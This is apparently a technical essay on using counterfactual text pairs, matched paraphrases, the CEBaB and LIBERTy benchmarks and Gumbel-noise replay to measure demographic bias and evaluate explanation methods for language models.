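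Comparing the edits with random variation in the models' answers would have given a very different picture. When Yang and colleagues sampled repeated answers to each unchanged prompt, the edits had a significantly larger effect than resampling in 14 of the 24 combinations. In 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase. (Reusing the same random draws for both prompts is another way to control this variation, but it too would leave the effect of rewording in place.)

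They also checked that the method could detect an effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, far more than after a paraphrase. They then asked the same question after making the patient one year older, which should have no effect. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no effect, and the fifth had a p-value just below the usual threshold (p = 0.046). These checks show that the test detects a huge effect and rarely finds one that isn't there, but they don't show that it would detect a modest effect in 100 cases.

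The re-analysis undermines the claim that these models react to gender in particular, but it does not show that their advice is safe to rely on. A model that changes its recommendation whenever someone rewords a message is still a problem for patients. The remedy is to make its recommendations more consistent across rewordings rather than to correct its treatment of women.

Some of the same researchers have since published a larger study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), with a different control. They repeated their analysis on only the cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation was the same before and after the edit, since physicians would probably have noticed if an edit had accidentally changed the medical content. In these cases, the accuracy of GPT-4o still fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points and that of DeepSeek-R1-32B by 14.2.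 The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, but a small change was almost guaranteed because the analysis excluded every case in which their majority recommendation changed.

The 14-point fall in accuracy is unlikely to be random variation, which should correct about as many answers as it makes wrong. But GPT-4o wrote the edited versions, and the study has no neutral paraphrases to compare them with, so we cannot tell how much of the fall comes from the changes in gender and tone and how much from GPT-4o's rewriting.

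### Size and direction

Flip rates and JSD measure the size of a change but not its direction. Direction matters because a bias pushes a model's output consistently one way, while rewording can push it either way.

Suppose rewording a question shifts the log-odds of a "yes" answer (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no") at random, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Suppose changing the gender from male to female also lowers the log-odds by 0.5 every time. The typical size of the shift (its root mean square) then rises only from 2 to √(2² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.06, which is easy to miss. But over 400 texts, the average shift would be about −0.5 with a standard error of 2 / √400 = 0.1, so a test of whether the average differs from 0 would almost certainly detect the effect.

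Yang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They had two Qwen3 models classify each of 4,472 biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. For each biography, they calculated the model's log-odds of "professor" for the gender-swapped version minus its log-odds for the paraphrase. They then used regression to estimate how this difference depended on the direction of the swap.

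Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, enough to reduce a probability of 0.50 to 0.38. But the probabilities were rarely near 0.50. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 units from one biography to another, so a shift of 0.5 hardly ever changed the answer. The larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher after a gender swap than after a paraphrase, and someone looking only at that difference might have called the model unbiased.

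The third re-analysis used DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decision scenarios in which researchers can vary a person's age, race and gender. Yang and colleagues compared 14 alternative profiles with a white 60-year-old man. None of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase on any of the five measures, but the re-analysis did not test the direction of the effects. For the larger Llama model, making the person Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, which would raise a 0.50 probability of "yes" to 0.73.

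An average shift of 1.00 in one direction over 70 scenarios would be surprising if rewording only moved the model back and forth at random. But the effect of rewording may not be entirely random. In another experiment, on pain treatment, Yang and colleagues found that paraphrases consistently moved an old model, GPT-2 Large, towards or away from denying treatment. The next step for DiscrimEval would be to compare each profile's average signed shift with that of its paraphrases, which they do not report. Without that comparison, the result of 0 out of 14 is weak evidence against a directional bias.

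### When the paraphrase changes the meaning

The test assumes that a paraphrase does not change the right answer, which is hard to guarantee in medicine. Even "fairly intense" may suggest slightly more pain than "somewhat intense", and pain is relevant to triage in a way that the patient's gender should not be.

Longer paraphrases can change much more. The edits that produced the colourful version of the message about sneezing were nearly four times the length of the original, so GPT-5.2 had to pad its paraphrase to approach the same amount of editing. It added that the pain was "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and asked whether to consider it urgent, though the patient had written neither. Such additions may help explain why the paraphrases for the uncertain edits changed ten more of the larger model's answers about visits per 100 than the edits themselves did.

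When a paraphrase changes the meaning, the output should change too, so comparing the targeted edit against it sets too high a threshold. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test conservative. But most paraphrases for the uncertain and colourful edits changed fewer tokens than the edits did, which would have made it easier for those edits to reach significance, as one of them did.

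Neither problem affects the gender results very much. In 98% of these cases, the paraphrase closely matched the size of the edit. The gender edits also had no significant effect when the researchers compared them with an even simpler change, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" to the start of the prompt.

The small samples are a more serious limitation. MedPerturb has 100 cases and DiscrimEval has 70 scenarios. Even with 919 exam questions, the smaller model's gap of 0.8 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.3 points, inferred from the reported p-value of 0.272. A true gap of 3 points, or about 28 questions, would be compatible with this result. Gender swaps were therefore not clearly worse than paraphrases, but gender may still have a modest effect.

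JSD also requires the model's probabilities for each answer, which some companies do not release. Researchers could then estimate the probabilities by sampling many answers, but this would cost more.

### Paraphrases that keep toxicity constant

The same control would work for toxic pairs. Rewording the civil message while keeping it civil would show how far the score moves when toxicity doesn't change. Double rewriting, which gives both texts the rewriter's habits, does not measure this.

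Besides containing insults, the rude version of the complaint about the software update begins with "Your" and ends with "you clowns", while the civil version never addresses the reader. This could matter because language models tend to wrongly treat "you" as a sign of toxicity. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that human raters had called non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar word and 51% of those with at least four such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

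A good set of controls for the complaint would therefore include one that addresses the reader politely. The scores below are invented.

| Version | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "The update deleted my saved files. Please restore them." | 0.30 | |
| "The update erased my saved files. Please bring them back." | 0.32 | +0.02 |
| "Your update deleted my saved files. Can you please restore them?" | 0.34 | +0.04 |
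| "Your stupid update deleted my saved files. Restore them, you clowns." | 0.40 | +0.10 |

If the averages over many complaints looked like this, the insults would account for about 0.06 of the 0.10, assuming the effects are additive. The direct effect of insults excludes the other 0.04, but the total effect of toxicity includes it if rude people address their readers more often.

The toxic message needs its own paraphrases, such as one that replaces "stupid" with "idiotic". Its score may have less room to rise than the civil message's score, so paraphrases of the civil message alone could give the wrong baseline.

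The hardest part is verifying that the toxicity stays constant. *Needling Through the Threads* (2025) paraphrased Reddit comments to protect the commenters' privacy and used Perspective to check that each toxicity score stayed within 0.2 of the original. That tolerance is reasonable for examples in a paper, but it is twice the size of the effect in the table. If Perspective were also the classifier under test, discarding every paraphrase that changed its score would remove the sensitivity that the control is meant to measure. The check should come from human raters who do not know which version is the original, or at least from a different classifier.

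People might have to write the toxic paraphrases, since language models may refuse to or may soften the insults. For pairs with small edits, like those in ParaDetox, a matched paraphrase would often need only one or two new words.

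## Restaurant reviews and synthetic CVs: human edits against a specified causal model

Many methods estimate, without a counterfactual text, how much each attribute of a text affects a model's output. Researchers can also use counterfactual pairs to check these estimates. They run the model on both versions of a text, measure the effect directly and compare it with each method's estimate. The check is only as reliable as the pairs, and two benchmarks obtain them in very different ways. CEBaB uses restaurant reviews edited by people, while LIBERTy uses texts generated by an artificial process whose causes are all known.

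### CEBaB: reviews edited one aspect at a time

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) began with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Crowd workers edited each review to change what it said about the food, service, noise or ambiance, and tried to keep everything else the same. An edit could make an aspect positive, negative or "unknown", meaning the review no longer reveals the writer's opinion of it. The edits brought the total to 15,089 texts.

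For example, the original review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter" when service is changed to positive, and "Excellent lobster and decor" when it is changed to unknown.

Five workers labelled every aspect of each text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the aspect had the intended value. The star ratings show how much each aspect matters to readers, which could not be learned from the film reviews edited to reverse their sentiment. The table compares each aspect's effect on these ratings with its effect on the predictions of BERT, which Abraham and colleagues had trained to predict the ratings.

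| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in readers' rating (stars) | Change in BERT's rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned. The effects are in the same order in both sets, but BERT's predictions seem to shift too much with service and ambiance, perhaps because good service often goes with good food in its training reviews.

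### The individual causal concept effect

The effect on a single text is the individual causal concept effect ("concept" here means attribute):

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

Here x is the original review, f gives the model's probability for each possible rating, and u stands for the circumstances behind the review, such as the meal. The first term is the model's average output over the reviews that the same circumstances would have produced if attribute C had been c′. Those reviews were never written, so Abraham and colleagues use the edited review x′ instead and estimate the effect as f(x′) − f(x).

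The effect is a list of changes in probability, one for each rating. Suppose a model gives a review probabilities of 0.6 for negative, 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for positive, and gives the edited version 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The effect is (−0.4, 0, +0.4). An explanation method that predicts (−0.2, 0, +0.2) has the right direction but half the right size. Abraham and colleagues therefore measure error in three ways. Cosine distance compares only the direction of the predicted and actual lists, a second measure compares only their size, and Euclidean distance combines both.

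### A simple baseline beats most explanation methods

The baseline uses another original review with the desired labels instead of writing a counterfactual. For the lobster review with good service, it could use any review that praises the food, service and ambiance without mentioning noise, even one about pizza. The table shows errors in explaining BERT, where lower is better.

| Method | Direction | Size | Both |
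|---|---|---|---|
| Matching baseline | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts BERT's output from the aspect labels. The next four methods use BERT's internal representations. INLP and CausaLM remove an attribute from them, TCAV searches them for a direction that represents the attribute, and ConceptSHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the attributes. TCAV and ConceptSHAP estimated the direction of an effect no better than random guessing.

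The comparison is somewhat unfair to these four. The baseline and S-Learner are given the attribute's new value and use predicted labels for all the aspects, while CausaLM and INLP can only estimate the effect of removing an attribute. Still, a user who wants to know how a model responds to reviews that mention bad service would learn more from a rough match than from most of these methods.

Later methods did much better by using counterfactual texts. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained a copy of the model to predict how the original would respond to an edited review. Training on human edits reduced the three errors for BERT to 0.35, 0.24 and 0.45. Training on matched reviews instead gave errors of 0.46, 0.39 and 0.63, still better than any earlier result.

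Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, asked ChatGPT to write the counterfactual. When the prompt included examples, the average error across five models and three error measures was 0.30, compared with 0.52 for the best method of finding a single match. A much smaller model trained on CEBaB's human edits did slightly better, at 0.28.

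### Errors in the answer key

These scores measure closeness to what CEBaB's workers wrote, and the workers had not eaten the meals. Some edits also change more than one thing. In one original review, the reviewer complains, "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant." To make the review negative about noise, a worker wrote that it is "an extremely loud restaurant". The rating fell from three stars to one, but the edit also removed the remark about hotels.

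In 176 cases, two workers edited the same review with the same goal. In most of these cases, the ratings of the two edits differed by at most one star, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that this variation has no major impact. That seems right for averages over hundreds of pairs, but CEBaB scores explanations one review at a time. For a single review, one star is more than the average effect of service, ambiance or noise, so the choice of editor can matter as much as the attribute.

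### LIBERTy: a causal model written in advance

Toker and colleagues avoid the problem of the missing author by designing the whole process that produces a text. They choose the attributes, write an equation for each one, and have GPT-4o turn the resulting values into prose. They then create the counterfactual by running the same process again with one value changed.

| Data set | Text | What a model has to predict | Pairs |
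|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with a personnel officer | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | A forum post about symptoms | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | A job applicant's personal statement | The applicant's quality, on three levels | 998 |

The texts average more than 300 words. The causal graph for violence comes from a study of nurses in Minnesota, and the other two graphs draw on medical knowledge and labour statistics.

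One of the published CV examples describes a fictional 41-year-old Black woman who works in digital marketing. She has a high school education, nine years of experience and a low socioeconomic status, and her profile lists no volunteering or certificates. Suppose we change her gender to male. The equations use numerical codes, starting at 0, for each attribute. Her race code is 0, her age group code is 1, and her gender code changes from 0 to 1. The process rounds each equation's result to the nearest available code. The noise values below are invented but consistent with her profile.

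| Attribute | Equation | Noise | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise | 0 | 0.40: high school | 0.80: bachelor's |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.45 × education + 0.25 × age + noise | 0.1 | 0.35: low | 0.80: medium |
| Experience | 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise | 0.1 | 0.60: 6–10 years | 0.90: 6–10 years |
| Volunteering | 0.2 × education + 0.3 × status + noise | −0.35 | −0.35: no | 0.15: no |
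| Certificates | 0.15 × (education + experience) + noise | 0 | 0.15: no | 0.30: no |
| Quality | 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise | 0 | 0.30: not recommended | 0.60: potential hire |

Changing the gender to male also gives the person in the counterfactual a degree, a higher status and a better quality rating. The education equation is not realistic, since American women are now more likely than men to have a degree. This pair would measure the total effect of gender, while a minimal pair would change the gender without changing the education.

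The example also shows why the noise matters. If her education noise had been −0.4, the first equation would have given 0 originally and 0.4 after the change, which both round to high school. The original CV would have been the same, but its counterfactual would have differed from it only in gender. One text can therefore have two different counterfactuals, and nobody could tell from the text which is correct. Toker and colleagues can tell because they recorded the noise when they generated the original, so they can carry out Pearl's abduction step by looking it up.

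### From attributes to text

GPT-4o receives the attribute values but not the graph. Toker and colleagues set its temperature to zero, so it always chooses the most probable next token and involves no random choices that could differ between the two texts. (In practice, commercial models sometimes answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero.)

Each combination of attributes would then produce only one text, and these texts would all tell much the same story. So Toker and colleagues add two more background variables, a persona and a template. The persona gives the applicant a motivation, a professional skill and a family anecdote, and the template gives the statement a structure based on a real one. There are 990 personas and 1,235 templates for the CVs. The persona and template stay fixed when an attribute changes, so the two versions tell roughly the same story.

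The published counterfactual for the marketing applicant changes her socioeconomic status from low to medium and leaves the other listed attributes alone. Both versions include the anecdote from her persona about interrupting a family dinner to explain a new testing strategy. But the counterfactual adds that she has led teams and increased client engagement, and drops the statement that her testing strategies significantly improved campaigns. A recruiter might care more about these changes than about her background.

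Changing a single word in the prompt can have such large effects because it slightly alters the probability of every later token. Suppose "data" had a probability of 0.41 and "creative" had 0.40. A tiny shift reverses their order, so GPT-4o writes "creative" instead, and the rest of the text has to fit that word. The same happens in a published interview with a nurse. Changing the nurse's gender moves the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care, as the equations allow, but the nurse is also no longer named James, and the account of the nurse's training is different.

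Thirteen annotators checked samples of the data and rated how plausible it was that the same person had written both texts in parallel worlds. The average was 4.44 out of 5, and the CVs scored lowest, at 4.07. Only 84.7% of the CVs' attribute values were recognisable in the text, compared with 97.9% for the interviews and 100% for the forum posts. Toker and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive attributes. If a CV never reveals the applicant's race, changing the race in the equations tells us little about how race affects a model's output.

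### Order-faithfulness

Explanation methods often give scores on arbitrary scales, so comparing those scores directly with an effect on probabilities can be unfair. Gat and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement called order-faithfulness. If an explanation ranks one change above another, the first change should have the larger causal effect.

Toker and colleagues turned this into a score. They take two changes to the same text and check, for each possible prediction, whether the explanation ranks their effects correctly. If a degree raises the probability of "recommended" by 0.30 and a change of age raises it by 0.05, an explanation that gives them values of 8 and 2 has the order right. The score is the share of correct orderings, so random guessing would get about 0.5 if there were no ties.

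The table shows averages over the three data sets and five models, except that the last method was tested only on disease detection. The error combines the same three distances as in CEBaB.

| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted attribute probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
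| Matching on predicted attribute values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactuals written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Removing the attribute from internal representations (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method fine-tunes a small model, DeBERTa, on the same task and then looks for texts that this model represents similarly. Some of its lead comes from explaining a model much like the one it uses. Its error is 0.16 when the model being explained is also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where the next-best method has an error of 0.52.

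### Why the ranking reversed

Counterfactuals written by a language model performed better than matching on CEBaB but worse on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues explain that language models edit text much as people do, so a model scores well on CEBaB by imitating the human editors. On LIBERTy, it would have to reproduce the actual data-generating process, which it has never been exposed to.

This is plausible, but the test also gives matching an advantage, because the matched texts come from the same equations, kinds of template and model (GPT-4o) as the answer key. Gemini has to estimate how much a change of gender should alter the applicant's education, and it edits an existing text where GPT-4o would write a new one. Part of its error may therefore come from editing too little. The result is good evidence that a rewriter's edits don't reflect the causal model, but weaker evidence that they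 would make poor minimal pairs.

The choice of prompt made a small difference. For the main experiments, Toker and colleagues used a prompt that told Gemini which attributes to keep and which might change as a result. They call it the best of four prompts, but their table shows better results for another, which lists all the other attributes together (an error of 0.54 against 0.57, and order-faithfulness of 0.58 against 0.54). Gemini does worse than matching with either prompt.

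The result also limits where a theorem by Gat and colleagues applies. The theorem states that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always rank average effects correctly, but its proof assumes that the model's average output is the same for the approximations as under the true intervention. Gemini's rewrites apparently do not meet that condition. When Toker and colleagues ranked whole attributes by average importance, the rewrites scored 0.77 for violence, 0.60 for CVs and 0.48 for disease.

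### Are proprietary models less sensitive to demographics?

Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly an attribute affects each model's predictions by adding up the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities. The example (−0.4, 0, +0.4) adds up to 0.8. The table compares some of the results with the attribute's effect on the correct answer according to the equations.

| Attribute changed | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | According to the equations |
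|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV: race | 0.417 | 0.374 | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| CV: gender | 0.208 | 0.283 | 0.432 | 0.369 |
| CV: age | 0.355 | 0.397 | 0.613 | 0.913 |
| CV: education | 0.679 | 0.437 | 1.297 | 1.357 |
| Violence: race | 0.724 | 0.224 | 0.350 | 0.484 |
| Violence: gender | 0.594 | 0.227 | 1.192 | 1.271 |

According to the paper's abstract, proprietary language models are much less sensitive to demographic attributes, probably because their developers trained them to be. GPT-4o, the only proprietary model in the study, does not show this low sensitivity consistently. In the violence data, it reacted to race more than any of the other four models did, and more than the equations specify.

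Low sensitivity in the CV data does not show that GPT-4o ignores demographics either. In these equations, race and gender affect an applicant's quality only through education and its consequences, so an accurate, unprejudiced model should still react to the pairs. GPT-4o reacts to education only half as strongly as the equations require, which may explain its weak reaction to gender.

Rewording could also account for some of the sensitivity. Llama's scores for the seven attributes in the violence data all lie between 0.208 and 0.227, though the true effects range from 0.484 to 1.271. Such similar scores look more like a general reaction to new wording than seven separate effects. A matched paraphrase, such as the one Yang and colleagues used for medical questions, would help show how much of each score comes from the wording.

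### Choosing between the two kinds of pair

Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver". They are exact for the process that generated them, but the process and the texts are synthetic. This may not matter much for testing explanation methods, since the task is to predict how a model will respond to a text, and synthetic texts can test that even if the equations are not true. But the reversed ranking is a reason for caution, because a method that does better than others on one process may do worse on another.

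For other purposes, the choice depends on whether one wants the direct or the total effect. To test whether a screening model penalises applicants for being women, a careful human edit that changes only the gender is better than a LIBERTy pair. LIBERTy's equations could produce minimal pairs if one held education and the other attributes at their original values, but GPT-4o might still add or drop achievements. For the total effect, LIBERTy's pairs include downstream changes that a human editor would omit, but the equations then have to be realistic, and LIBERTy's are not meant to be.

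The distinction hardly arises in CEBaB, because its causal graph has no links between the four aspects. In real restaurants, though, a loud room usually has a worse ambiance, so a realistic counterfactual for noise would often change both.

### What a causal model of toxicity would need

No equation for toxicity is obviously correct, but a model like LIBERTy's would have to take a position on at least the following variables.

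| Variable | Causes | When toxicity changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Background noise | Stays the same |
| Topic and claims | Background noise | Stay the same |
| Dialect | Background noise | Stays the same |
| Toxicity of the wording | Anger, topic, norms of the forum | Set to the new value |
| Length, and whether the text addresses the reader | Toxicity, the writer's habits | Recomputed |
| Text | All of the above, persona, template | Written again |
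| Toxicity label | Text, earlier conversation, the people rating it | Recomputed |

The table separates the toxicity of the wording from the label. In LIBERTy, attributes come before the text, so toxicity would have to be a choice the writer makes, such as whether to insult someone. A label comes later and depends on who gives it. According to *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), more conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators from outside a group gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people or women. If the equations used the label as the attribute, "making a comment toxic" could mean changing its dialect or who rates it.

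Claims need their own variable because raters may still label a hateful claim toxic when the wording is civil. Typos are harder to place in the causal model. If anger causes both insults and typos, an edit that removes the insults should keep the typos, but if people who decide to be civil also proofread, the edit should remove both. The size of each effect is also uncertain, including how many words an insult adds to a message.

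A language model would also have to write the toxic half of each pair, and it might soften the insults. If it did, the counterfactual would still be exact for the specified process, but the text would be less toxic than the process's equations describe.

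## Replaying a language model's own random choices

When a language model writes a text, the background noise is the set of random numbers used to choose its words. A researcher can store those numbers or partly work them out afterwards, which nobody can do for the circumstances behind a human comment. Generating the text again with the same numbers but a different model or prompt gives a counterfactual text in Pearl's sense, without a rewriter.

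### Adding noise and taking the largest total

A language model gives every possible next token v a score ℓ(v). The probability of v is exp(ℓ(v)) divided by the sum of exp(ℓ) over all tokens. Normally, the software then picks a token at random with these probabilities.

The Gumbel-max trick makes this random pick by drawing a separate noise value g(v) for each token, adding it to the token's score, and choosing the token with the largest total. If the noise follows the standard Gumbel distribution, the trick chooses each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. Each noise value is g = −ln(−ln r), where r is a new random number between 0 and 1. For example, r = 0.8 gives g = 1.50.

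Suppose a model has written "Your update is" and has only three possible next words: "late", "bad" and "stupid", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. We can use the logarithms of these probabilities as scores. We then intervene on the model to lower the score of "stupid", by 0.2 in a mild version and by 1 in a strong one, and keep the noise the same.

| Word | Score | Noise | Total | Total, mild change | Total, strong change |
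|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "late" | −0.69 | 0.20 | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| "bad" | −1.20 | 0.40 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| "stupid" | −1.61 | 1.50 | −0.11 | −0.31 | −1.11 |

The original model writes "stupid". It would still have written "stupid" after the mild change, but "late" after the strong one. Nothing random remains once the noise is fixed, so the scores and the noise form a structural causal model. For a whole sentence, the program repeats the calculation at each position, and each word it chooses affects the scores of later words.

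### Inferring the noise behind a finished sentence

Usually nobody has stored the noise. *Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper by Ravfogel and colleagues, shows how to draw noise values consistent with a sentence the model has already written. This is Pearl's abduction step, and it works as follows for each position in the sentence.

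1. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of exp(ℓ). In the example this shift is zero, because the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's score, allowing only values below the winning total.
3. Subtract each token's score from its total to get its noise.

The researcher then runs the altered model with this noise to generate the counterfactual sentence.

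The observed word narrows down the noise but does not determine it. If the winning total for "stupid" had been 1.39 instead of −0.11, its noise would have been 3.00, and it would have won even after the strong change. Averaged over all the noise consistent with the original choice, the counterfactual probability that "stupid" still wins after the strong change is 42%. Under an intervention, which takes a fresh draw from the altered model, the probability is only 8%.

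The paper's appendix gives the procedure correctly, but its pseudocode draws the observed word's noise from the standard Gumbel distribution, even though an improbable word must have had unusually high noise to be chosen. In the example, the pseudocode would keep "stupid" only 13% of the time. If the experiments used this pseudocode, they exaggerate how much the interventions change.

### Side effects on unrelated text

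Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used the method to check whether common interventions change only what they are meant to change. They took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and had GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b continue each one for up to 25 tokens. They then generated the counterfactual continuations with altered versions of these models, using three kinds of alteration.

- Knowledge editing changes a few of the model's weights to replace one fact. One edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand.
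- Steering came in two versions. One was meant to make the model more truthful, and the other to make text about men resemble text about women.
- Instruction tuning trains the whole model to follow instructions.

A precise edit should leave nearly all Wikipedia sentences unchanged, because few of them are about the Louvre or koalas. The table shows how much of the original sentence the counterfactual typically repeated before the first difference. It also shows how similar the two sentences are in meaning, as scored by another language model, where 1 means identical.

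| Alteration | Model | Share repeated | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge editing, Louvre | GPT2-XL | about 50% | 0.986 |
| Knowledge editing, koalas | GPT2-XL | about 50% | 0.976 |
| Steering, gender | GPT2-XL | about 30% | 0.863 |
| Steering, gender | LLaMA3-8b | about 30% | 0.867 |
| Steering, truthfulness | LLaMA3-8b | about 30% | 0.873 |
| Instruction tuning | LLaMA3-8b | about 24% | 0.870 |

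The paper also prints five randomly chosen pairs for each alteration. Steering and instruction tuning changed all 20 of their sentences, while knowledge editing changed 2 of 10. In one of those two, the koala edit changed a moth's location from Mexico to Switzerland and Italy, so the edit may have affected what the model writes about animal habitats in general.

The share repeated is a harsh measure, because it counts nothing after the first difference. Instruction tuning turned a plant's common name from "nodding goosefoot" into "leafy goosefoot", and the measure treats this much like a completely new sentence. Other changes were larger. A man whom the original model described as a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission became a member of the House of Representatives. (Both descriptions are false, since he was an academic.)

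Calling these changes side effects is fair for knowledge editing, which has a narrow target, but less fair for instruction tuning, which developers use to change a model's behaviour broadly. It would also help to compare each alteration with an equally large random change to the model, much as Yang and colleagues compared gender swaps with matched paraphrases.

Small changes spread partly because each new word affects the later ones, as in the LIBERTy texts. They also spread because the noise is tied to a position in the text rather than to a word. If the counterfactual gains an extra word near the start, the program chooses every later word with the noise originally used for the word after it. This would matter for toxicity, because insults usually add words.

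### What gender steering did to biographies

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also looked at text that the interventions were meant to change. They had a LLaMA3 model continue 500 biographies of men, then generated the counterfactuals under gender steering. Of the counterfactuals, 52.2% contained only female pronouns, 23.2% only male ones, 16.6% both and 7.6% none. In one, a professor who "received his B.S. in chemistry" became "she" but still "received his B.S." The original noise at that position favoured "his", which may be why the word stayed.

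Professions changed too. One assistant professor taught marketing and entrepreneurship in the original but early childhood education in the counterfactual. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues suggest two explanations. The steering may have included the difference in professions, because they computed it from unpaired biographies of men and women. Or, once the model had written "she", its own associations may have changed the profession. Paired texts are meant to remove the first kind of confounding from steering vectors, but the second effect would remain even with perfect pairs.

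For the Louvre edit, the original texts were 75 sentences in which GPT2-XL placed the museum in Paris. After the edit, 45.4% of the counterfactuals still mentioned Paris. The inferred noise makes "Paris" more likely because the original sentences contained it, just as it made "stupid" more likely in the three-word example. The edited model would therefore not necessarily place the Louvre in Paris nearly half the time.

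### Same probabilities, different counterfactuals

The main objection to the method is that the Gumbel-max trick is only one of many ways to turn noise into words. Others can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals.

One alternative, inverse transform sampling, lays the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the word where a single random number falls. With the order "late", "bad", "stupid", the word "stupid" covers the line from 0.80 to 1. The strong change makes the three probabilities 0.57, 0.34 and 0.08, so "bad" covers 0.57 to 0.92 and "stupid" covers only 0.92 to 1. A number that originally gave "stupid" can then give "bad" or "stupid", but never "late".

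The table shows what would have replaced "stupid" under four mechanisms. In the last one, the program draws independent noise for the original and altered models.

| Mechanism | Still "stupid" | "late" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 42% | 36% | 22% |
| Line, in the order "late", "bad", "stupid" | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| Line, in the order "bad", "late", "stupid" | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| Separate noise for each model | 8% | 57% | 34% |

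For each model, original and altered, all four mechanisms give the same word frequencies, so we could not determine which row is right from any amount of text from either model.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues chose Gumbel noise because it is simple, widely used and counterfactually stable, which means that the chosen word can change only to a word whose probability has grown by a larger factor. In the example, the strong change raises the probabilities of "late" and "bad" by the same factor, so a model that originally wrote "bad" should still write it. Gumbel noise guarantees that it does, whereas placing the words on a line in the first order would change "bad" to "late" 24% of the time, merely because of their positions.

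They also prove that Gumbel noise is the only kind that gives the model's usual probabilities when a program chooses among more than two words in a particular way. The program must add independent noise from one distribution to each word's score and take the word with the highest total. The assumption that words are chosen this way comes from a 1927 theory of human choice by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It rules out inverse transform sampling, but its only justification is that it seems natural. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms are possible and that some are also stable.

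### Storing the noise instead of inferring it

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, avoid much of this problem by building the Gumbel-max trick into the program that generates the text. The program then really does choose tokens this way, and they can replay the noise it actually used. Saving a noise value for every token in the vocabulary would take a lot of memory, so they save the state of the random number generator at each position and recreate the noise when they need it.

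Chatzi and colleagues change words in the prompt or the output and leave the model unchanged. In one test, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a magical island. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and reused the original random noise to generate the rest. The next sentence stayed the same, but the ending changed from Lyra losing everything she loves to Maeve being reunited with her lost sailor. Removing the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words of the story.

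For a larger test, Chatzi and colleagues replaced single words in answers to 2,000 questions and regenerated the rest of each answer. Replaying the noise kept the text closer to the original than fresh noise did, both with Gumbel noise and with inverse transform sampling, and Gumbel noise kept it closest. Stability would suggest this result, but the result does not show that Gumbel counterfactuals are the correct ones. They note that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

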